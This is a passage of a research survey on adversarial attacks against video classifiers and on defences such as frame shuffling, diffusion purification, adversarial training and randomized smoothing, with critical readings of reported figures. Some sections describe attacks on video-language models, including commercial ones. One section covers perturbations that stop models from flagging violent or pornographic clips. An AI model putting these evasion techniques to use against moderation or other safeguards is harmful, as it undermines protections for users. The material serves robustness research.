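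$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}\cos\big(\varphi(x+\eta_k),\,\varphi(x+\delta_n)\big)+\sum_{j\in\{-2,-1,1,2\}}\cos\big(\varphi(x+\delta_n),\,\varphi(x+\delta_{n+j})\big)$$

The first sum separates the attacked picture's features from those of the original, with random noise η added to the original to prevent overfitting. The second sum separates the features of frames one or two steps apart, which are very similar in a real video.

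Kim and colleagues also made universal versions of temporal translation, I2V and a plain multi-step gradient attack, all with a budget of 16/255, twice that of Plinskiy and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives average success rates on SlowFast, TPN and the non-local network, each in two sizes. For video surrogates, Kim and colleagues include the surrogate itself in their averages. The table excludes it, so those rows cover five targets and the last two cover six.

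| Surrogate | Attack, made universal | Kinetics-400 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | Plain gradient steps | 53.8% | 21.2% |
| SlowFast | Temporal translation | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| Non-local network | Plain gradient steps | 50.1% | 19.9% |
| Non-local network | Temporal translation | 60.8% | 27.1% |
| TPN | Plain gradient steps | 56.0% | 20.9% |
| TPN | Temporal translation | 48.3% | 13.0% |
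| ResNet-101 (images) | I2V | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-101 (images) | Kim and colleagues | 79.3% | 52.0% |

Temporal translation improved transfer from two of the three video surrogates. It made transfer from TPN worse, probably because the optimisation failed. On UCF-101, TPN itself misclassified only 6.9% of the perturbed videos, compared with 6.4% without any attack.

Those two figures also suggest that Kim and colleagues count videos the targets already mislabeled as successful attacks. If so, the rates for Kinetics-400 are inflated, because the targets mislabel 28.6% of clean videos on average. A 79.3% success rate would then mean that the attack fooled the targets on about 71% of the videos they had labeled correctly. On UCF-101, where the targets make fewer mistakes, the share would be about 47%.

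The advantage over I2V is large on both datasets, but the term that separates neighbouring frames may not account for all of it, because the added noise also helps. In a test with equal computation, Kim and colleagues got better results from four noise samples and two neighbouring frames than from six noise samples and no neighbours. This supports using temporal information, although the gain could also come from having more varied patterns in the perturbation, since a model that resists one pattern may still be fooled by another.

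A perturbation of only two alternating frames did about as well as one of 32 frames. It switches pattern at every frame, and a pixel's value can jump by up to 32 brightness levels each time. Kim and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible because of the norm limit, but that limit does not restrict flicker.

BMTC, another transfer attack, varies the background instead of the timing. It mixes other backgrounds into the video with a temporal consistency constraint. This makes sense for UCF-101 and Kinetics, where a surrogate may depend heavily on the scene behind the action.

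### When the surrogate learned other actions

An attacker may not know which videos or labels the target's developers used. *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) tested this case with a surrogate trained on UCF-101 and a target trained on Kinetics-400. Both were R(2+1)D networks, so they differed mainly in their training data. Kinetics-400 has a close match for 70 of the 101 classes in UCF-101.

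With a perturbation budget of 4/255, a single gradient-sign step on the surrogate made the target misclassify 15.7% of the videos it had classified correctly. A multi-step attack fooled the target on only 10.5% because the perturbations overfit to the surrogate, which transfer attacks have to avoid. Gupta and colleagues' own attack also takes one step, but it moves the video's features relative to a random direction in the surrogate's feature space. It fooled the target on 17.1%.

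They also report that the target mislabelled 50.1% of the videos under this attack. This figure describes the same result, but it is higher because the target had already mislabelled about 40% of the clean videos. Read alone, it makes the attack look three times as effective as it was.

A few queries help considerably. If the label doesn't change, the attack tries a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones to avoid testing the same features again. Ten queries raised the share of correct labels removed to 29.1%, and 1,000 raised it to 34.7%. A thousand random perturbations removed 5.4%.

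Transfer almost failed against a 3D network trained on Something-Something, where frame order matters more. The attack removed 2.8% of the correct labels with one query and 15.6% with 1,000. These rates probably differ from Kim and colleagues' partly because the budget was a quarter of theirs. The budget was the same for Kinetics and Something-Something, so it can't explain the drop between them.

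### Attacking a public pretrained model

Instead of training a video network from scratch, many developers download a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of videos, and adapt it to their own task. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can download the same model and use it as a surrogate. The paper's attack, TVA, needs no queries, labels or knowledge of the task, but it works best if the attacker knows or guesses which foundation model the developer chose.

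TVA changes the video to increase the sum of three losses, all computed from the foundation model's features for each frame:

- The L1 loss is the total difference between the clean and attacked features.
- The contrastive loss compares each frame with its own attacked version and with other frames. It rises when the attacked frame's features resemble those of other frames more than those of its own clean version.
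- The temporal loss rises when neighbouring attacked frames have dissimilar features, which is the same idea as in Kim and colleagues' attack.

Lu and colleagues computed the contrastive loss in both directions, from clean frames to attacked ones and back, because the two directions give different gradients. The attack maximises this loss, so it pushes each frame's clean and attacked features apart, although the paper describes the two-way loss as aligning them.

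Adapting a foundation model weakens transfer. The gradient at the input is a product of terms from all the layers, so fine-tuning those layers for a new task can change the gradient's direction. The evidence that a contrastive loss repairs this problem comes from experiments, not from the derivation.

The main experiment was on temporal action detection, in which a program finds the actions in a long video and marks when each begins and ends. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how accurately a detector labels and times the actions, with 100% for perfect detection. The surrogate, on which the perturbations were made, was VideoMAE, a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. Three of the four detectors add their own layers on top of an unchanged VideoMAE, while the fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes it. The attack used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and only four gradient steps.

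| Attack | Three detectors with unchanged VideoMAE, THUMOS14 | AdaTAD, THUMOS14 | AdaTAD, Charades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.03% | 53.17% | 36.05% |
| Plain gradient steps | 7.61% | 21.08% | 10.10% |
| FTM, the best earlier attack on AdaTAD | 3.85% | 14.17% | 8.82% |
| TVA with momentum | 0.28% | 4.07% | 6.25% |
| TVA combined with FTM | 0.55% | 3.05% | 5.71% |

Momentum carries part of the previous gradients into each step, and FTM mixes perturbations into the surrogate's features during the attack. TVA and FTM together caused the fall from 53.17% to 3.05%. TVA with momentum but without FTM left 4.07%, far below the 14.17% left by FTM alone.

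The three detectors with an unchanged VideoMAE use the surrogate as their first part, so the attack on them is close to a white-box attack. Even plain gradient steps leave them almost useless. AdaTAD is the better test of transfer, and it kept more of its performance under every attack in the table.

Most of TVA's advantage comes from the contrastive loss. The L1 loss with momentum left AdaTAD at 19.18% mAP. Adding the contrastive loss cut this to 4.84%, whereas adding the temporal loss instead cut it only to 17.91%. Using all three losses gave 4.07%, so adding the temporal loss to the other two lowered mAP by 0.77 percentage points, hardly more than the variation between random seeds. The contrastive loss treats frames as separate items, which worked much better than comparing whole videos, but it doesn't depend on frame order.

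### Video-language models

Lu and colleagues also attacked models that write answers to questions about videos. Here the success rate is the share of correct answers that the attack changes. The table compares TVA's success rate with that of the best alternative for each target. The rates are averaged over the 20 tasks of MVBench and three of SEED-Bench, two sets of questions about videos.

| Surrogate | Target | Questions | TVA | Best alternative |
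|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | VideoLLaVA | MVBench | 42.1% | 29.5% |
| LanguageBind | VideoLLaVA | SEED-Bench | 53.9% | 33.3% |
| QFormer | VideoChat2 | SEED-Bench | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | MVBench | 52.8% | 51.5% |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | SEED-Bench | 61.4% | 59.1% |

TVA is clearly ahead only on VideoLLaVA. On the other models, a standard attack with momentum comes within about two points, and on VideoChat2 it beats TVA on action-recognition questions by 66.1% to 57.1%. The SEED-Bench tests used 100 videos per task, so differences of one or two points could easily disappear with other videos.

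These surrogates are the public vision components that the targets are built on. Commercial models are a harder test because outsiders don't know what they contain. With SigLIP as the surrogate and the budget doubled to 16/255, TVA changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers about actions and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. Lu and colleagues don't compare these rates with those for random noise of the same size, so it's unclear how many answers would have changed anyway. Newer models have since replaced both and may respond differently.

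### FeatureFool's distortion

*FeatureFool* (October 2025) doesn't query the target model. It presents this as unprecedented for video, although temporal translation, I2V and U3D don't query the target either. Unlike those three, it needs no optimisation. It takes a second video, finds the frame with the most movement, and uses a 3D network to compute which pixels in that frame most support the network's decision. The map of these pixels looks like a faint sketch of the scene. The attack multiplies the map by a strength setting α, normally 0.4, and adds the result to every frame of the video under attack.

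In the main experiment, which used 100 videos from each of three datasets, the reported success rates were 70% to 74% on C3D and I3D. The map in those tests came from the model under attack. When a map from C3D was used against I3D, or the reverse, the rates were 64% to 68%, but both models had been trained on the same dataset.

The FeatureFool paper calls its change barely perceptible, mainly in comparison with attacks that paste patches, watermarks or scrolling comments onto the video. Norm-limited attacks are a stricter comparison. A perturbation within a budget of 8/255 has a PSNR of at least 30.1 decibels, which is the value when every pixel value changes by the full 8 levels. FeatureFool's average PSNR is below this minimum in five of its six tests, at between 28.6 and 30.0 decibels. The attacks in Plinskiy and colleagues' benchmark average 41.9 to 46.3 decibels, so FeatureFool's typical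 change is roughly four to eight times as large. Its SSIM, at 0.87 to 0.89, is also lower than theirs.

FeatureFool compares less unfavourably with transfer attacks that have a budget of 16/255. Their PSNR can fall as low as 24.0 decibels, so an attack that uses most of that budget may distort the video more than FeatureFool does. With α at only 0.1, FeatureFool's PSNR rose to between 32.8 and 35.0 decibels, but its success rate fell to between 19% and 30%.

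Even these distortion figures are doubtful. Doubling α can at most double the change to each value, so it should lower PSNR by no more than about 6 decibels. Yet when α rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the reported PSNR fell by 11 to 18 decibels in all six tests. The maps or videos may have differed between the two settings, or the figures may contain an error.

FeatureFool also attacked two video-language models with 60 clips of violence, crime or pornography. One model failed to recognise the harmful content in about 76% of cases and the other in about 71%. These rates only roughly indicate the risk to content moderation, because there were so few clips and the same doubts apply about the size of the change.

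### How much do video models depend on motion?

Attacks from image models do at least as well as attacks from video surrogates that average over time. I2V does much better than temporal translation when each video gets its own perturbation. With a universal perturbation, it does about as well as temporal translation from the best video surrogate. On the five targets they share, I2V's universal perturbation succeeds on 66.2% of Kinetics videos and 32.9% of UCF-101 videos, compared with 65.3% and 34.5% for temporal translation.

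FeatureFool adds the same picture to every frame and still succeeds on most videos, much like Li and colleagues' repeated frame on UCF-101. Both attacks work without movement in the perturbation, which suggests that the target models depend heavily on appearance.

But this doesn't show that video models ignore motion, because a perturbation that doesn't move can still alter motion features. I2V also differs from temporal translation in two ways, since it uses an image model and attacks features instead of the label, and either difference could contribute to the gap between them. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that attacking features isn't enough to explain the gap. In their test, attacking features removed 17.1% of the correct labels, and the best attack on labels removed 16.6%. However, that test used one gradient step and a different dataset.

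How a perturbation changes from frame to frame seems to matter more for transfer than whether the surrogate is an image or video model. Kim and colleagues' attack used the same image model as I2V but beat I2V by 13 points on Kinetics and 21 on UCF-101, partly by making neighbouring frames differ. TVA gained very little from a similar loss, but it was already attacking a video model's features and had little performance left to remove.

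Nearly all of this evidence comes from Kinetics and UCF-101, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action. Gupta and colleagues' weak results on Something-Something fit the idea that appearance attacks fail when labels depend on motion, but their surrogate had also learned very different actions. A better test would run I2V and Kim and colleagues' attack against models trained on Jester or Something-Something, and compare them with attacks made on a video surrogate trained on the same dataset. If the image-model attacks still did as well there, relying on motion would give these models little protection.

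## Which models and defences hold up under attack?

Accuracy figures from separate papers can't show which models and defences hold up, because each paper sets up its own test. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacks only videos that all its models label correctly, mostly with a perturbation budget of 4/255. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses budgets of 10/255 to 16/255, on networks that typically label only about half of the clean videos correctly. An accuracy of 45% under attack would therefore be a large drop from 100% in the first paper, but only a small drop from about 50% in the second. Papers also differ in clip length, frame sampling and the rule for combining clips, all of which affect how easily an attacker can change the label.

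### Nineteen models under one protocol

VCR-Bench, the benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, keeps most of these choices consistent. It includes 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defences. The main tests use 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos and a white-box budget of 8/255. The published averages cover 19 models, and the table lists nine of them.

| Model | Correct on clean videos | Attack success rate | Correct under attack |
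|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% |
| Video Swin | 74.77% | 62.03% | 28.39% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| TANet | 60.55% | 67.03% | 19.96% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
| C2D | 66.93% | 69.21% | 20.61% |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |

UniFormerV2 is the most accurate model on clean videos, but the attacks fooled it in 68.89% of cases. The attack success rate against TPN was nine percentage points lower, yet UniFormerV2 still labels slightly more videos correctly under attack than TPN (25.48%) because its clean accuracy is much higher.

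The results suggest that whether a model is a convolutional network or a transformer matters little, since both types appear near the top and the bottom of the ranking. Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that the way a model combines frames matters more, but there is less evidence for this. TSN and C2D both combine frames only by pooling, but their success rates are 11 points apart. TAdaFormer adapts its weights to the surrounding frames, which might explain its lead, but TANet also adapts to the video in this way and does much worse.

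The sample is also small, at 100 videos. If a model labels 80 of them correctly, chance can shift its success rate under a single attack by about 11 points in either direction. Averaging over several attacks only partly reduces this error, because every attack uses the same videos. The 27-point gap between TAdaFormer and R(2+1)D is probably real, but the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable.

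Attacks on TAdaFormer, the leading model, produced the largest distortion in the benchmark, with a typical change of about 4 brightness levels compared with 2.5 for MViTv2. Plinskiy and colleagues take this as a sign that fooling TAdaFormer requires a more visible perturbation. But these attacks also ran for 18.86 iterations on average, close to the white-box limit of 20, and longer attacks have more steps in which to push the perturbation towards its maximum allowed size. Many may have run out of steps before succeeding, so TAdaFormer could do worse in a longer test.

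The averages also mix strong attacks with weak ones. Without a defence, the basic iterative gradient-sign attack (I-FGSM) succeeded 93.0% of the time across all models, while StAdv, which shifts pixels instead of adding noise, succeeded 9.6% of the time. With I-FGSM succeeding so often, few models can have resisted it much better than the rest, so the differences in the table probably come mostly from weaker attacks.

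### When the attacker knows the defence

Many defences alter the video x before it reaches the classifier f, so the full system computes f(P(x)), where P is the defence. A non-adaptive attack computes its perturbation against f alone, and P is applied only in the final test. An adaptive attack computes its perturbation against f(P(x)).

This can be difficult if P includes a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding. Attackers then use an approximation called BPDA. They run the real defence, compute the classifier's gradient at its output, and apply that gradient to the original video as if the defence had changed nothing. If P is random, they average the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

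An attacker who knows the defence can do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can always ignore that knowledge. If an adaptive attack, which is designed around the defence, does worse than a non-adaptive one, it was poorly designed or stopped too early, and the result is weak evidence that the defence works.

### Shuffling, median filters and consistency checks

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, found that shuffling a video's frames weakens an adversarial perturbation much more than it impairs recognition of the video. They used 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four networks had all labelled correctly. When they replaced all of a video's frames with copies of one frame, the networks still labelled 62% to 69% of the videos correctly.

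The perturbations' effect depended much more on their place in the clip. A gradient-sign attack with a budget of 4/255 cut I3D's accuracy to 0.3%. The researchers then filled the clip with copies of one attacked frame, perturbation included, and accuracy rose to 61.1%. Each copy of the perturbation still matched the picture underneath, but nearly all of them were now at the wrong point in the clip.

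Hwang and colleagues' defence builds a new clip by copying short runs of frames from randomly chosen nearby positions. For example, frames 10 to 12 of the new clip might come from frames 14 to 16 of the original. The defence does this ten times and combines the predictions. Against the non-adaptive gradient-sign attack, I3D's accuracy rose to 94.1% and SlowFast's to 89.1%, but X3D's reached only 37.6%. Under an adaptive attack with EOT, I3D kept 97.6% of its correct labels. This is higher than under the non-adaptive attack, which suggests the adaptive attack was too weak. Hwang and colleagues suggest there are too many possible frame orders for EOT to cover.

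Jiang and colleagues later tested the same defence with the same budget on Kinetics-400, using a non-local network.

| Attack on the shuffling defence | Knows the defence? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step gradient signs | No | 86% |
| Multi-step gradient signs with BPDA | Yes | 6% |
| Temporal translation | No | 4% |
| EOT with BPDA | Yes | 3% |

An adaptive attack therefore removes nearly all the protection. Temporal translation defeats shuffling even without being adapted to it. It averages gradients over shifted copies of the clip, so its perturbations still work when the frames are reordered.

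A temporal median filter replaces each pixel's value with the middle of its values in that frame and the neighbouring ones. If a pixel has the values 100, 108 and 101 in three successive frames, the filter changes the 108 to 101. This removes a flash in a single frame but not a change that lasts for two of the three frames, so the filter should work best against attacks on isolated frames. VCR-Bench tests it against attacks that can change every frame.

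The next table gives attack success rates from the benchmark, averaged over all models. The last column is for an attack by Korhonen and colleagues.

| Defence | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum | Korhonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| Frame shuffling | 92.8% | 88.0% | 66.3% |
| Temporal median | 94.6% | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 92.5% | 86.0% | 49.1% |
| Crop and resize | 87.5% | 78.1% | 24.5% |
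| Rotation | 79.4% | 67.5% | 16.8% |

Plinskiy and colleagues report results against adaptive attacks where the defence allows it, and they mark none of the results given here as non-adaptive. Against the basic attack, shuffling made almost no difference and the median filter did slightly worse than no defence. Rotating the frames did best, although it has nothing to do with time, but it still left only 14.0% of all videos correctly labelled, compared with 5.2% without a defence. The benchmark's figures imply that rotation also lowers accuracy on clean videos, from about 74% to 68%.

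Consistency checks try to detect an attack but don't recover the correct label. AdvIT, a detector discussed by Wang and colleagues and in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, uses optical flow to test whether consecutive frames are consistent. Perturbations confined to a few frames should be easy to detect this way. But an attacker who knows about the check can add a penalty for inconsistency between frames to the attack's loss. Wang and colleagues note that a related set of spatial and temporal defences has only been tested in a black-box setting.

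### Purifying the video

VideoPure uses a diffusion model, a network that generates videos by removing noise step by step. Because it has learned what ordinary videos look like, it should restore the scene without restoring the perturbation. The defence needs no retraining of the classifier and works as follows:

1. It compresses the video into a smaller array that the diffusion model can process.
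2. It adds noise over six steps. The model predicts this noise from the video itself, and VideoPure gives every frame the noise predicted for the first frame.
3. It removes the noise again. Each step yields an estimate of the clean video, which VideoPure pushes away from the attacked input while using optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent.
4. It classifies all seven estimates and takes the most common label.

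Sharing the first frame's noise raised accuracy under a non-adaptive attack from 36.6% to 94.1%. With separately predicted noise, the model reconstructed the video so well that it also reproduced the perturbation.

Jiang and colleagues tested the full defence on one UCF-101 video per class, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. DiffAttack, in the table, is an adaptive attack that saves memory by computing gradients through the diffusion steps in segments.

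| Attack on VideoPure | Knows the defence? | Non-local network | SlowFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96% | 98% |
| Multi-step gradient signs | No | 94.1% | 75.2% |
| The same, with BPDA | Yes | 100% | 90.1% |
| The same, with DiffAttack | Yes | 89.1% | 63.4% |
| Temporal translation | No | 55.4% | 68.3% |
| Temporal translation with BPDA | Yes | 80.2% | 85.1% |
| EOT with BPDA | Yes | 97.0% | 91.0% |

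The adaptive attack with BPDA left the non-local network's accuracy higher than on clean videos. Raising the budget from 4 to 16 levels didn't strengthen the attack, though it cut accuracy under the non-adaptive attack from 94.1% to 73.3%. Both results strongly suggest that the adaptive attack was following a useless gradient. BPDA assumes that purification leaves the video almost unchanged, but VideoPure is designed to push its estimates away from the input. Without that push and the flow correction, the same attack cut accuracy to 69.3%.

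An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so a defence's lowest accuracy across attacks is more informative than the average, which Jiang and colleagues use to rank defences. Over their six attacks, VideoPure averages 85.9% on the non-local network, but its minimum is 55.4% there and 63.4% on SlowFast. DiffPure, an older diffusion defence, has minimums of 39.6% and 52.5% in the same tests, and undefended models keep less than 12%. VideoPure therefore offers some protection, although a better adaptive attack might lower its figures further.

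A stronger set of attacks, AutoAttack, left VideoPure with 73.3% accuracy, but Jiang and colleagues ran it on only 30 videos because one part of it took 10.3 hours per video. AutoAttack reduced accuracy less than temporal translation, which uses no knowledge of the defence. This again suggests that the adaptive attack was too weak. Purification takes 8.5 seconds per video on an ordinary graphics card, too slow for most live streams. VCR-Bench includes VideoPure, but its published comparison of defences has no figures for it.

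### Training on attacked videos

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. At each training step, it attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights θ so that the model labels the attacked videos correctly:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

An inner attack with ten steps adds ten forward and backward passes through the network for every batch of videos, which takes a lot of compute when each video has many frames.

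Kinfu and Vidal tested this on UCF-101 in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*. The strongest training attack produced the weakest model, the opposite of what they expected. In the table, all training attacks except the last have a budget of 8 levels.

| Training | Clean videos | Attack of 4 levels | Attack of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% |
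| Step size that makes the attack strongest | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% |
| Half that step size | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% |
| Step size equal to the budget | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% |
| Budget rising from 0 to 12 levels | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% |

Even the best of these models loses about 31 points of accuracy on clean videos and still mislabels most videos under an attack of 8 levels. Kinfu and Vidal add a network that cleans the video first and report 81.1% accuracy on clean videos and 63.8% under the same attack. They acknowledge that the attack didn't target the cleaning network, so the 63.8% doesn't measure accuracy under an adaptive attack.

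The training also protected much less against a kind of attack it hadn't included. In a test on 100 videos, training a model on four other kinds of attack raised its accuracy under the flickering attack only from 42.3% to 53.1%. Under an attack on the border of each frame, accuracy rose from 0% to 80.2%.

Wang and colleagues reduce the computation by using a single attack step. To compensate, they use a blur to separate each frame's fine detail from its coarse shapes, then combine that detail with the coarse shapes of a different frame. Perturbations tend to consist of fine detail, so this discourages the network from relying on it. The training also rewards similar predictions for weakly and strongly altered versions of a video.

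On UCF-101, training a small 3D network (ResNet-18) this way took 40 minutes, compared with 102 for ordinary adversarial training. Video Swin took 115 minutes instead of 372. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the method also raised accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 10/255, from 30.4% to 35.7% on the 3D network and from 27.1% to 46.2% on Video Swin. The speed-up of nearly 490% that Wang and colleagues highlight is relative to a slower method that adds a restoration network.

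Some of their other figures are implausible. On HMDB-51, the 3D network with ordinary adversarial training labelled 15.7% of clean videos correctly but 26.4% of videos under a multi-step gradient attack. An untargeted attack that works shouldn't raise accuracy, so this attack must have failed or the two tests used different conditions. The AutoAttack figures are easier to believe because they never exceed those for clean videos.

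### Models with a router and several experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains several networks, called experts, and a small router that decides which to use for each video. This saves computation but gives attackers another part to target. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models in which the router picks one of four experts.

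Their white-box attack raises the classifier's loss and steers the router towards the expert in which it had the least confidence, which they assume is the weakest. The attack favours perturbations that change the output a lot for their size. It also takes smaller steps in frames that have had large gradients.

A model that had gone through ordinary adversarial training labelled 49.8% of clean UCF-101 videos correctly. With a budget of 8/255, a standard multi-step attack cut this to 22.1%. Adjusting the step size for each frame lowered it to 18.8%, and also favouring large changes in output lowered it to 15.1%. Attacking the router as well lowered it to 5.0%. Most of the gain over the standard attack therefore came from targeting the router, and the per-frame steps contributed about three points.

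The defence trains the router, then the experts that the attack shows to be weak, and finally the whole model. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. The dense model has no selective routing, so Wang and colleagues don't report the joint attack for it.

| Model and training | Clean videos | AutoAttack | Joint attack | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, ordinary adversarial training | 54.5% | 23.3% | – | 4.79 |
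| Mixture of experts, ordinary adversarial training | 49.2% | 21.4% | 6.2% | 1.83 |
| Mixture of experts, joint training | 54.3% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 1.83 |

Joint training raised accuracy under the new attack from 6.2% to 34.0%, and the model needs about 62% less computation than the dense one. The 34.0% is partly due to training on closely related attacks. The AutoAttack result is better evidence of a general improvement because AutoAttack wasn't used in training. The model still misclassifies about two thirds of the videos under either attack.

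### Guarantees for video

Tests like these can only show that particular attacks failed. A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes randomized smoothing as the strongest certified defence. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

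Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a perturbation this withstands. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label wins with a probability of at least p, the label can't change within an L2 distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. On C3D's 602,112 values, that covers an even change of only 0.19 brightness levels per value. A change of 8 levels everywhere has an L2 norm of 24.3, and certifying against it with the same p would take noise about ten times as large as the whole pixel range.

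The guarantee covers every pattern within that distance, including flicker, single-frame changes and low-rank perturbations, so the attacker gains nothing by using the time axis. But the distance is too small to cover most attacks in this literature. Pony and colleagues computed faint colour offsets for single videos, with a mean change of 1% of the pixel range, and even these have an L2 norm of at least 37 on a 90-frame clip at 224×224 pixels.

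Smoothing also reduces accuracy and slows classification. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, I3D with smoothing correctly labelled 77.9% of the clean videos it had labelled correctly without smoothing. Classification takes longer because the system has to classify many noisy copies of each video. It estimates p from this sample, so each certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022) extend smoothing to video classifiers in *Smooth-Reduce*. Their method divides the input into patches and takes the maximum or mean of the predictions, without retraining the network. They report larger certified distances than earlier smoothing methods achieved and describe their video certificates as meaningful.

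*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how researchers have used asymmetric noise to certify regions that extend further in some directions than in others. Ordinary Gaussian noise certifies the same distance in every direction. For video, asymmetric noise might let a certificate cover larger changes when they are slow, and therefore harder to notice, than when they flicker.
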